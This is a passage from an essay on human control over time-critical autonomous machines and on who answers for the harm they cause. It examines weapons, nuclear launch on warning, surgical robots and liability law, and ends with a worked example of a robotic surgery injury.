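The disagreement narrows once the target is specified. A ballistic missile has nobody aboard, and a commander can consider nearly everything relevant to intercepting one beforehand. Asaro's principle applies there mainly to the risk of hitting an aircraft by mistake. If the target is a person in a street, most of what matters becomes known only at the time, so Asaro's case against relying on an earlier decision is strong.

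Asaro's requirement also rules out token human approval, because a badly trained person who must quickly confirm a list of targets may be "no better than an automaton".

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offer a test that does not depend on when the person decides. They want people to keep enough influence over a system, and understand it well enough, to answer for what it does, and they set two necessary conditions for this.

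**Tracking** means the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Good results alone do not prove this. In one example, an image classifier seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. To find out what a system tracks, one has to ask how it would behave if the important fact changed and everything else stayed the same.

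**Tracing** requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and its possible effects. That person must also be able to see that others may rightly hold them responsible. The decision that makes someone responsible can come much earlier than the harm. Drunk drivers may be unable to control their cars when they crash, but they are responsible because they chose to drink before driving.

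The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado failed the tracking test. Its commanders wanted to stop enemy missiles without killing their allies, but once the Tornado's identification equipment had failed, the battery would have responded the same way to a friendly jet as to a hostile missile on the same path.

It is less clear whether the battery met the tracing condition. The operators knew that they would answer for firing, but the Army had trained them to trust the computer. John Hawley, the Army psychologist, understood this problem and had warned about it, but he did not decide how crews used the system. Senior commanders did, and they could at least have known that the encrypted identification code worked badly, because earlier exercises had shown it. If it is enough that someone could have known, it is easy to claim after an accident that the condition was met. The condition protects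 people only if someone has the knowledge and uses it beforehand.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the two conditions to take a position between Asaro and the legal scholar Mark Roorda, who holds that NATO's procedures for choosing targets can provide enough control. They agree with Roorda that a person need not be close to the attack in time or space, but they doubt a procedure can guarantee that a busy commander understands a complicated weapon.

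Their account also suggests that people can keep a system with limited abilities under control by simplifying its surroundings, for example by giving self-driving cars separate lanes. Safe corridors for returning aircraft would do the same for an air-defence battery. Control does not make an action right, though. A commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack may meet both conditions for control.

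### What an advance decision needs

Suppose that people fix a machine's rules beforehand and tell it what to do when none of them applies. The risk of serious harm is then

risk = f × e + (1 − f) × d

where f is the share of situations that people planned for, e is the chance of serious harm in those situations, and d is the chance of serious harm from the default action. If the plans cover 95% of situations, with a 1% chance of harm in them, and the default leads to harm 15% of the time, the total risk is about 1.7%. If the default always ends in disaster, the risk rises to about 6%, even though the machine performs just as well within its plans.

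A good advance decision therefore needs foreseeable situations (a high f), testable behaviour (because only tests can show that e is low) and a tolerable default (a low d). The machine must also detect when it is outside the planned situations. The two crashed landers detected that something was wrong but applied a rule meant for a different fault.

Situations are easier to foresee in some settings than in others. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean but not in close combat on the ground, where a child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. In 2009, Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan when radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. He authorised fire, but it was the wrong place, and two Rangers were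 wounded. Trained people with several sources of information can therefore be wrong too. Ramos thinks software might have helped by pointing out contradictions, but he would still leave the decision to a person.

Tests are useful only if people deploy the same system they tested. Some systems keep learning from new data during use, and Homeland Security Newswire points out that certification may then lose its value. An enemy could also use decoys to influence what the system learns. Freezing the software after testing avoids these problems, but the system then adapts more slowly.

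Burak Oktenli argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that a system should by default pause before any high-stakes action and abort if authorisation does not arrive in time. It could still move a sensor or collect data by itself, since such steps do little harm and people can reverse them. The authorisation check should sit outside the AI system, so that an enemy who deceives the AI cannot also make it authorise its own actions. A separate check is an advantage, but aborting can do harm, since a patient would die if a defibrillator waited for permission.

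Defibrillators meet the three requirements best. Doctors know the dangerous rhythms well, trials have measured how the settings work in patients, and a needless shock rarely kills. A drone that chooses its own targets in a city has a tolerable default if it can disarm itself and land, but nobody can foresee or test more than a small part of what it may encounter.

### Nuclear launch on warning

Under a policy of launch on warning, a state fires its nuclear missiles after receiving a sensor warning of an attack but before the enemy's warheads arrive, so that the attack doesn't destroy the missiles first. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia, and one from a nearby submarine might take 12. If detecting the attack and carrying out a launch order take ten minutes together, the leader has 20 minutes to decide in the first case and two in the second. Several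 nuclear states have promised to leave the decision to humans, even though there is so little time and the decision could kill millions of people.

Their reasons are easier to see after estimating how likely an alarm is to be real. Suppose the chance of a surprise attack on any day is one in a million, and the warning system produces a convincing false alarm once in 10,000 days, or about every 27 years. An alarm is then about 100 times as likely to be false as real. These numbers are illustrative, and the odds would shift during a crisis. Designers cannot test the system against a real attack, and a mistaken launch could not be undone. Waiting is dangerous too, but a state with missiles on submarines at sea could still retaliate after an attack.

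On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the early-warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellite system, and the ground radars showed nothing. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had probably triggered the warnings.

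A programmer could have turned Petrov's reasoning into a rule to ignore any attack with fewer than, say, 50 missiles. That rule would have failed in November 1979, when a training scenario made American warning computers display a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked other sensors and found no missiles. A programmer could write a rule for that too, but in both cases somebody recognised a fault that the machine had no rule for.

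These successes do not prove that people judge warnings reliably. Warning systems have never had a real nuclear attack to detect, so an officer who dismissed every alarm would have had a perfect record. Petrov also had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have rejected the warning themselves. Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing* summarises an analysis by the political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, and it still credits human judgement with preventing a possible catastrophe in several Cold War false alarms. The case for keeping people involved is that an unnecessary launch is the most dangerous error, and a person provides another chance to prevent it.

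The Soviet Union automated part of its response to a nuclear attack. Its Perimeter system, also called "Dead Hand", monitored for signs of an attack. If it could not reach the country's leaders, it could pass the authority to launch to a lower-ranking operator, as Schwartz and Horowitz explain. This changed who could decide, but a person still had to act. Perimeter addressed lost communications more than a lack of time. It might even have given leaders more time, because they could wait out a doubtful warning if they knew that the country would retaliate even if they were killed. The danger was that something other than an attack might cut communications during a crisis and give a frightened junior officer the power to start a nuclear war.

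Some American analysts want a similar system for the United States. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with former US officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, argues that Russia needs an automated chain of command but the United States does not.

A leader might also automate a launch to make a threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz presented more than 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 citizens with a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens NATO with nuclear weapons. When a machine controlled the launch, citizens were over 13% more likely to believe that Russia would carry out the threat, and the politicians were about 9% more likely to favour abandoning Estonia's defence. Most people did not change their position. Here the purpose of deciding in advance is to rule out second thoughts, not to cope with a shortage of time. Devitt, by contrast, wants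 people to decide in advance so that they can think properly.

The United States, Britain and France committed themselves to human control over nuclear weapons in 2022. China and the United States made a similar statement in November 2024. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, by Paul Scharre and Michael Depp (War on the Rocks, 2026), calls that statement a valuable first step. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly called for exclusive human control over nuclear command systems, but no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution, according to *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, on the Russian site Pravda.Ru. The article also cites a South China Morning Post report of talks between Russia, China and the United States around a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, but mentions no agreement.

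These promises are hard to verify, because countries can count missile silos in satellite images but can't check software that way. They also cover the decision to launch more clearly than the information behind it. A president with two minutes to respond to an AI system's report that an attack is under way may have little else to go on.

### When people choose the urgency

Military planners often set their own deadlines, unlike Petrov, who could not change a missile's flight time. During Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in early 2026, US Central Command claimed that its forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Homeland Security Newswire reports that AI-assisted systems helped them keep up that pace. Scharre and Depp say AI supported intelligence analysis and planning in Iran, so the campaign is not evidence that machines decided to attack.

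A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but people can still give each one careful thought because they can review targets in parallel. If two people spent an hour on each target, the work would take 2,000 person-hours a day, or about 83 people on duty around the clock. Planners may also have examined many of the targets weeks earlier. We therefore can't infer from the total how long anyone considered a particular strike. The time for each decision depends on how many targets commanders choose and how many reviewers they assign.

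Asaro argues that people who must decide in haste are less responsible for their mistakes, and that it is therefore irresponsible to design or use systems that make such haste more likely. This argument applies to commanders who set a pace that no reviewer can match. They should not then cite the reviewers' slowness as a reason to delegate. They may have a good military reason for the pace, such as hitting missile launchers before the enemy can move or fire them, but that reason does not apply to every building on the list.

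An opinion article in The Cipher Brief replies that the opponent sets the pace. If one side lets machines run the whole cycle from observation to action and the other waits for human approval, the slower side may lose. The article's best evidence comes from computer security. According to an industry tracker, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack on it fell below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. A defender who takes a week to approve a fix may well be too late.

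This is a good argument for automatic repairs, which a defender can usually reverse, but it does not easily apply to lethal attacks. The article treats repairing an isolated computer and killing people as different decisions. It also cites reports that Israeli operators in Gaza could not properly check the targets they approved from an AI system called Lavender, because they were under extreme pressure to strike at a high pace. If those reports are right, human review slowed the attacks a little without making them much safer.

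A useful test is whether the deadline would remain if one's own side slowed down, as it would with an incoming missile but usually not with a strike on a fuel depot. The test is harder to apply when both sides speed up because each expects the other to. Neither can safely slow down alone, but they might be able to slow down together. The nuclear powers have begun to attempt this by promising to keep humans in control.

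### Opposite American rules for urgent decisions

Urgency has opposite effects in two sets of American rules. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 exempts some supervised systems that defend against time-critical attacks from its most senior review, while the FDA's guidance treats a clinician's lack of time to check software as a reason to oversee it.

The FDA and the Pentagon treat urgency differently partly because their purposes differ. The FDA protects patients from products that companies want to sell, whereas the Pentagon regulates its own forces, who may die if a defence responds too late. But patients can also die if a sepsis alarm is late, so the danger of delay alone does not explain the difference.

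The FDA's approach fits better with the idea that people can exercise control in advance. A machine should be checked more thoroughly before people rely on it if they will have little time to check it in use. The Pentagon still requires testing for the exempt weapons, and the exemption is reasonable for a proven battery that commanders must move quickly to a new base. But battlefield urgency is a poor reason to exempt a new design from a review that can take place years before the weapon is used.

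## Who answers for the harm

The people who fixed a machine's rules beforehand may seem the obvious ones to answer for the harm it does. Two philosophers have argued that sometimes there is nobody it would be fair to blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, made the case for machines that learn, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

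1. People are to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what happened and knew, or could have foreseen, the relevant facts.
2. The operator had no control once the machine was acting by itself.
3. The designers could not foresee what the machine would do, because it had learned from its own experience.
4. It makes no sense to blame the machine.
5. So nobody is to blame.

Matthias gives the example of a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times will fall, but it could not have predicted this wait. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to blame the manufacturer for the wait, though selling such lifts without a proper warning might still be wrong.

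Sparrow imagines an uncrewed aircraft that knowingly bombs surrendering soldiers. The programmers may have warned the buyers that it could choose wrong targets, and they can't control its choices any more than parents can control their grown children. The commander who sent it accepted a risk, as an officer does when firing long-range artillery, but Sparrow thinks it unfair to hold the commander responsible if the machine really chooses its own targets. Punishing the machine would be pointless unless it could suffer. Sparrow takes it as a moral premise that a war can be just only if somebody can answer for the deaths in it, and concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

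### What the lack of time changes

Lack of time supports only the premise about the operator. Even when the operator has no time to react, the designers may understand the machine well, as the makers of implanted defibrillators do.

Matthias draws the same distinction in his own example of delay. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars, and because of a sandstorm and the slow radio link, the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias blames nobody and treats this as an ordinary accident whose cost society shares. The responsibility gap arises only when the vehicle steers itself and has learned on Mars which ground looks safe.

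Few of the machines in the seven cases learned in this way. The software on Perseverance and Schiaparelli followed fixed rules, and the experimental surgical robots learned from recordings before the operation, not during it. A trained neural network can still surprise its makers, but they can test it and measure how often it fails. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they don't rule out an error in a particular case, but he demands more foresight than blame requires. A carmaker can't predict which brake will fail, but it is to blame if it knew that one in a hundred would fail and sold the cars anyway.

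Sparrow is concerned about speed mainly because it will tempt armies to stop asking for human approval. He also doubts that approval would settle who is responsible. If a pilot must rely on a computer's display to tell friend from foe, it is unclear how far the pilot is responsible for shooting at the wrong aircraft. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado in 2003 was in a similar position.

The argument also doesn't specify when a person must have had control to be responsible for a harm. If only control at the moment of action counts, almost any fast machine creates a responsibility gap. If earlier control counts too, as it does for drunk drivers, the gap shrinks to harms that nobody could reasonably have foreseen or prevented at any stage.

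### Four kinds of gap

After an accident, people may want more than someone to blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four kinds of responsibility that can be missing. The examples in the table are not from the paper.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for wrongdoing | A surgical robot makes an error that no reasonable test would have found |
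| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons to those affected | An anaesthetist cannot explain an alarm because the maker keeps the model secret |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that explain their actions to citizens | The full US report on the Patriot shootdowns remains classified |
| Active responsibility | People who see it as their duty to prevent harm, and can do so | Nobody measured how long Schiaparelli's warning flag stayed set |

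Matthias and Sparrow deal mainly with culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that a gap in culpability can arise even without a learning machine, because large organisations have long spread decisions over so many people that each has an excuse. They say the gap matters because people who expect to escape blame have less reason to be careful, victims are less likely to receive compensation, and the public may look for a scapegoat.

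A half-second deadline can excuse an operator from blame, but not the other failures in the table, because engineers have months before the event to look for dangers, and hospitals and governments have months afterwards to explain it.

### Replies to the argument

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts the replies by whether they deny that such gaps exist, accept them without much concern, or accept them and worry. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that they exist, because he regards responsibility as a flexible practice that can include new kinds of technology. This challenges both the narrow conditions for responsibility in the first premise and the claim that a machine can have no place in the practice. People can correct a machine or withdraw it from use, but that does not compensate an injured patient, and it is hard to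 see it as punishment in Sparrow's sense.

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Peter Königs (2022) asks those who believe in such gaps to specify when one would occur and why it would be bad, a more cautious position than denying outright that gaps exist. The second question challenges Sparrow's added premise that a just war requires someone to answer for each death. It leaves the rest of Sparrow's argument largely intact, since a gap could exist and do little damage.

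Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp (2023) argue in *The risks of autonomous machines* that there isn't necessarily a responsibility gap when neither the operator nor the machine is to blame for a harm. In their view, some of these harms are nobody's fault. For the others, designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame because they let an unacceptably risky machine into use. The real fault in those cases is a "control gap", meaning that the machine has less control over its own behaviour than it should have.

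This is the most useful reply for time-critical machines because it focuses on decisions that people had time to make. A defibrillator that gives a rare needless shock despite careful programming may leave nobody to blame, whereas a missile battery that cannot tell a returning jet from a missile has a control gap. The reply's weakness is that dozens of people may have helped to set the risk, and indirect blame can then be spread among so many of them that nobody changes anything.

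In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) accepts responsibility gaps and welcomes some of them. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, as when a doctor has one ventilator and two patients. Letting a machine choose could spare the doctor a heavy burden. But someone would still owe the family of the patient who died an explanation of the rule the machine followed and of who chose it.

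### Blame for the nearest person

In practice, one person often gets too much of the blame for an accident. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares human operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A "moral crumple zone" protects the technical system and its makers by putting the blame on the nearest operator. The recommended reprimand for the Patriot officer who ordered launchers to "ready" fits this description quite well.

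A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, fits it only partly. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving. The safety driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. An attentive driver would probably have had time to react, so there was some basis for blaming the driver. But Uber had designed the job in a way that made inattention likely, and federal investigators also criticised its weak safety procedures.

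Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, describes how organisations can produce this outcome without intending it. A legal duty of oversight becomes a prompt on the operator's screen. The operator who confirms it is formally responsible, but may no longer have any practical chance to question the system. Longo recommends explicitly assigning responsibility to each role beforehand. This helps only if the people in those roles also have the time and information to fulfil their responsibilities.

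Tom Lawton and colleagues (2024) warn that clinicians may become "liability sinks" for AI. If the software only recommends and the clinician decides, the clinician can be at fault for accepting bad advice or rejecting good advice, while the developer can point out that its product never made a decision.

Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) ran an experiment that indicates how juries might respond. They asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had received advice from software in an imagined case of injury. When the software recommended standard care, doctors who followed the advice were judged more favourably than those who rejected it. Rejecting advice to give unusual care offered no similar protection. Real jurors hear witnesses and deliberate together, so the experiment is only a rough guide, but it suggests that software could put pressure on a doctor's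 judgement even when the doctor is formally free to ignore it.

### What the formal results assume

Jiang and Naumov (2025) try to settle the question mathematically in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*. They call a person responsible for a bad outcome if that person could have prevented it whatever anyone else did. A responsibility gap exists if the outcome occurs and nobody is responsible in this sense. The opposite problem is diffusion, in which several people are responsible and can blame each other.

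Their definition can apply to a surgical robot. Suppose the manufacturer sets the robot's speed, and the surgeon then decides whether to press stop when the robot makes a mistake.

| Manufacturer's choice | Surgeon presses stop | Surgeon does not |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Injury | Injury |
| Slow | No injury | Injury |

If the robot is fast, the surgeon cannot prevent the injury and so is not responsible for it. Oddly, the manufacturer is not responsible either, because a slow robot prevents the injury only if the surgeon reacts. The table has the same structure as one of Jiang and Naumov's examples, in which a prisoner escapes execution only if a clemency board and then a governor both support clemency.

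Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, propose a way to assign responsibility when nobody is directly responsible for a harm. In the surgical case, the manufacturer could have chosen the slow setting, and then the surgeon would have been responsible for any injury. The manufacturer is therefore "second-order" responsible, meaning responsible for the fact that nobody was. They prove that if each of n parties acts once, in a known order, somebody is always responsible at some level up to n. Second-order responsibility captures the manufacturer's real fault, which was to give the surgeon a stop button that couldn't be used in time.

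Under the definition used in the proof, a party is responsible only if it could have prevented the harm with certainty. Most safety measures lower a risk without removing it, so a manufacturer that could have cut the risk from 5% to 0.1% would not count as responsible. The definition also does not include fault. In another example, a man brakes at a yellow light and a lorry hits him from behind. He counts as responsible because he could have driven on, while the lorry driver does not, because by then the lorry could not have stopped. The model does not take into account whether the lorry was following too closely.

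They also show that checking for gaps becomes extremely hard in general as the number of parties grows. Four parties with two choices each have only 16 combinations, which a person could check by hand. Deciding which choices belong in the table is harder.

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, make a stronger claim, that in some groups of people and AI systems no fair allocation of responsibility can exist. They require four things of an allocation:

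- Only those whose actions affected the outcome receive a share.
- Nobody's share is larger than their ability to foresee the outcome.
- At least one share is more than trivial.
- The shares add up to 1.

They then consider a loop of n people and AI systems that respond to one another. The AI systems' autonomy, A, is a number from 0 to 1. It combines how far a system acts outside what a person would approve with how independently it forms its beliefs, and the least autonomous system in the loop sets the value. If nobody in the loop can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − A, a full allocation is impossible when

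n × (1 − A) < 1

With three members and an autonomy of 0.7, the shares of responsibility can add up to at most 0.9, so at least a tenth belongs to nobody.

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends mostly on the assumptions. By definition, nobody outside the loop affects the outcomes in question, which excludes a manufacturer that set the speed limit or a commander who chose the area. The proof that such outcomes exist assumes that outsiders cannot change the rules by which members of the loop respond, but outsiders can still change what those members respond to. Limiting a person's blame to their degree of foresight is also odd, because someone who fires into a crowd with a 10% chance of hitting anyone deserves more than a tenth of the blame for a resulting death.

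The conditions are also too weak because they allow AI systems to receive shares of responsibility. In a loop of one doctor and two programs, an allocation could give two-thirds of the responsibility to the programs and still count as legitimate, even though software cannot pay compensation or apologise.

Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem only on 3,000 artificial examples, which they acknowledge can show that it is consistent but not that it fits real systems. Their clinical example has an autonomy of 0.175, well below the threshold of 0.667, so allocation is possible there. The theorem also requires a feedback loop that includes a person. If a machine does harm before anyone can respond, no such loop exists during the event, so the theorem does not cover the most time-critical cases.

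### War

Courts can award damages without solving the philosophical problem. In war, however, the law makes it hard to hold a person or a state liable for a machine's mistake.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders answer for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine is hard to apply to a machine, because it requires a subordinate who commits a crime, and a machine has no criminal intent. A commander can still be directly guilty of launching an unlawful attack, but war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so an honest mistake made in ten seconds would rarely qualify.

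Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* argues that autonomy obscures command responsibility without removing it, since people still assign the machine its task and set its limits. It compares autonomous weapons with landmines, for which a claims commission ordered Eritrea to pay Ethiopia $1.5 million after their 1998–2000 war. According to the article, the commission did not accept that the mines' continued operation without human oversight broke the chain of responsibility. The award is a useful precedent for making states pay, but the article gives the wrong year for Petrov's false alarm, so its account of the award needs checking too.

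A state is responsible for unlawful acts of its armed forces, even if nobody identifies the soldier or programmer at fault. But if an army took reasonable precautions and civilians died anyway, the attack may have been lawful, and the state may owe their families nothing. Even when a claim is sound, the victims usually depend on their own government to pursue it. The relatives of the people killed in the Zaporizhzhia strike would face both obstacles.

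States sometimes pay without accepting blame. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655. It did not admit liability, and the Navy had punished nobody.

Soldiers have even fewer remedies against their own side. American service members generally cannot sue their government for injuries arising from their service. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court also protected military suppliers from lawsuits when the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of dangers it knew about. The family of the Navy pilot killed by a Patriot in 2003 would therefore have found it very difficult to sue either the Army or the manufacturer.

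### Space

The space treaties put liability on states, even when a private company flies the spacecraft. The Liability Convention of 1972 places it on the "launching state", meaning any state that launches an object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. Several states can be liable for the same object, and a victim state can claim the full amount from any of them.

Liability under the convention depends on where the damage occurs. If a spacecraft injures people on the ground or hits an aircraft in flight, the launching state must pay regardless of fault. If it damages another state's spacecraft anywhere else, the claimant must prove fault. The convention does not define fault, so the parties would again have to argue about who could have foreseen a software error. If Hakuto-R had fallen on another country's lander, Japan and the United States, where the rocket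 took off, might both have faced a claim, and lawyers would have argued over whether an inadequate simulation was negligent.

The best-known claim concerned Cosmos 954, a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite that scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978. Canada asked for about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million. The case shows that states can settle without identifying a culprit, and that the rule of full compensation does not ensure full payment. The convention does not cover a state's own citizens. When a lander destroys its customers' cargo, contracts usually decide who bears the loss.

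### Medicine

A patient who sues for malpractice must show that a clinician fell below the standard of competent colleagues and that this caused the injury. A clinician is not negligent for failing to react in a quarter of a second if nobody could have, but may be negligent for using the machine on an unsuitable patient.

Under product liability law in the United States, a patient can usually sue the manufacturer over a defective design or an inadequate warning, but there is a large exception for devices that have passed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's artery after his doctor inflated it beyond its rated pressure. The Supreme Court held, eight to one, that federal law barred his state-law claims because they would have imposed safety requirements different from the FDA's. Patients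 can still sue if the manufacturer broke the federal rules.

The court reasoned that a jury sees the injured patient but not the people the device has helped. Cardiologists had a similar problem with reports of defibrillators that failed to shock. But under the ruling, patients with high-risk devices, including implanted defibrillators, have weaker rights to sue than patients with many less strictly reviewed products. Many surgical robots have reached the market by a shorter route, as substantially equivalent to an earlier device. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the court had allowed claims over a device cleared this way. It noted that the FDA spent about 20 hours on average on such a review, compared with 1,200 on premarket approval.

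In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), Washington State's Supreme Court held that the maker of the da Vinci surgical robot had to warn the hospital that bought it of the robot's dangers, even if the company had already warned the surgeon. The rule makes sense because the hospital decides which surgeons may use the robot and how much training they need.

The European Union's new product liability directive applies to products, including software and AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if a company refuses or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use. A court may also take into account that a product keeps learning after its sale. This removes much of Matthias's problem for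 compensation. Manufacturers can still escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may abolish this defence.

The EU's AI Act aims to prevent harm. Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias and stop them safely. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with enough competence, training and authority. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the later one for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

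The word "effectively" could matter for fast machines. A surgical robot's stop button hardly provides effective oversight if it works only after the injury, so a regulator could require the robot to move more slowly or pause before each cut. No court has yet decided how strictly to interpret the duty of effective oversight.

### Compensation, explanation, punishment and prevention

An injured person may want money, the truth, a penalty for the culprit and an assurance that the harm won't happen again, and these aims require different rules.

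| Rule | Compensation | Explanation | Punishment | Prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command responsibility | Rarely | At a trial | Yes | By deterring commanders |
| State responsibility in war | If the act was unlawful and the state pays | If the state opens its files | No | Weak |
| Space liability | Without fault on Earth, with fault in space | Not required | No | States have a reason to supervise companies |
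| Malpractice | If a clinician was negligent | Through evidence in court | Rarely | Pressure on clinicians |
| US product liability | Yes, unless federal law bars the claim | Through evidence in court | Sometimes, by extra damages | Pressure on manufacturers |
| EU product liability | Yes, without fault | Through disclosure | No | Pressure on manufacturers |
| EU AI Act oversight duty | No | Partly, through records | Fines | Its main purpose |

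New Zealand deliberately separates two of these aims. A public scheme pays people injured by medical treatment without requiring them to prove that a surgeon or a machine was at fault. In return, they give up most rights to sue for damages. However, patients learn little from the payment itself about what went wrong.

Punishing people for an accident can also make it harder to explain, because people who fear a penalty have a reason to hide what they know. American law partly addresses this for transport accidents by keeping the NTSB's conclusions about the cause out of lawsuits for damages. Investigators can then concentrate on preventing the next accident, while courts hear the facts separately.

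### Half a second in an operating room

Suppose a robot is removing a gallbladder by itself while a surgeon watches, ready to stop it. The robot's instrument visibly leaves the planned path and half a second later cuts the main bile duct, an injury that needs major repair.

The surgeon could not have prevented the cut. If the robot responds like the one in the rabbit trial, the fastest plausible stop takes

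0.23 s (reaction) + 0.29 s (machine) = 0.52 s

which is 0.02 seconds too late. A surgeon who needed a full second to recognise the error would be 0.79 seconds late. At 50 mm a second, the instrument travelled 25 mm before it cut. At 5 mm a second, the same distance would have taken five seconds and left the surgeon about 4.7 seconds to notice the error and react.

The rest depends on what people knew. Suppose the facts are these:

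| Party | What it knew | What it could have changed | What it owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | At full speed, 2 test operations in 1,000 ended in such an error | The speed limit, or a pause before each cut | Compensation, its test data and a corrected robot |
| Hospital | Staff had reported two near misses | The speed setting, the training and the choice of patients | Compensation for its own negligence, an honest account and a halt to similar operations |
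| Surgeon | The instructions and the patient's scans, but neither the test results nor the near misses | Whether to use the robot on this patient | Immediate care, an honest account and a report |
| Regulator | Average test results, which did not separate fast from slow operation | The conditions for sale | An investigation and a warning to other hospitals |

A common test of negligence compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent. If slower movement adds 4.5 seconds to each of 100 approaches, the operation takes 7.5 minutes longer, which costs $300 at $40 a minute. If a bile duct injury costs $300,000, a risk of 2 in 1,000 amounts to an expected $600 per operation. If surgeons could prevent nine in ten of these injuries at the slower speed, the precaution would avoid $540 of expected harm, and the manufacturer should have taken it. If they could prevent only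 four in ten, it would avoid $240, less than it costs, and the manufacturer would do better to require approval before each cut.

The manufacturer knew about the danger and chose a speed at which supervision could not work, and the hospital had its own warning and ignored it, so there is no gap in culpability here. The surgeon would be the most likely moral crumple zone, because the patient met the surgeon and the surgeon's name is on the record. A fair investigation would have to obtain the test data and near-miss reports before judging the surgeon.

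The patient's chance of compensation depends heavily on the jurisdiction and the type of approval. In the EU, if the manufacturer sold the robot after the new directive applied, the patient could rely on an obvious malfunction and would not have to prove negligence. In the United States, the patient could probably sue over the design if the robot had come to market as equivalent to an earlier device. If it had premarket approval, *Riegel* would block most such claims, and the patient might have to pursue the hospital or the surgeon. Suing the FDA for approving the robot would almost certainly fail, because American law protects most regulatory judgements from such claims.

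Slightly different facts would change who is to blame. If the surgeon had known about both near misses and used the fast setting to finish early, the surgeon would share the blame, even though nobody could have stopped the last movement. If the manufacturer had told the regulator how much more dangerous the fast setting was, the regulator would have to explain why it allowed the setting.

Suppose instead that careful tests had found no such error in 100,000 operations, the hospital had trained its staff well, and the patient had agreed to the remaining risk. There may be nobody to punish, and a malpractice claim would fail. The patient would still need the duct repaired, an explanation based on the robot's records, and money to live on during recovery. The patient could get that money under the EU directive or a scheme like New Zealand's without having to prove that anyone was at fault.
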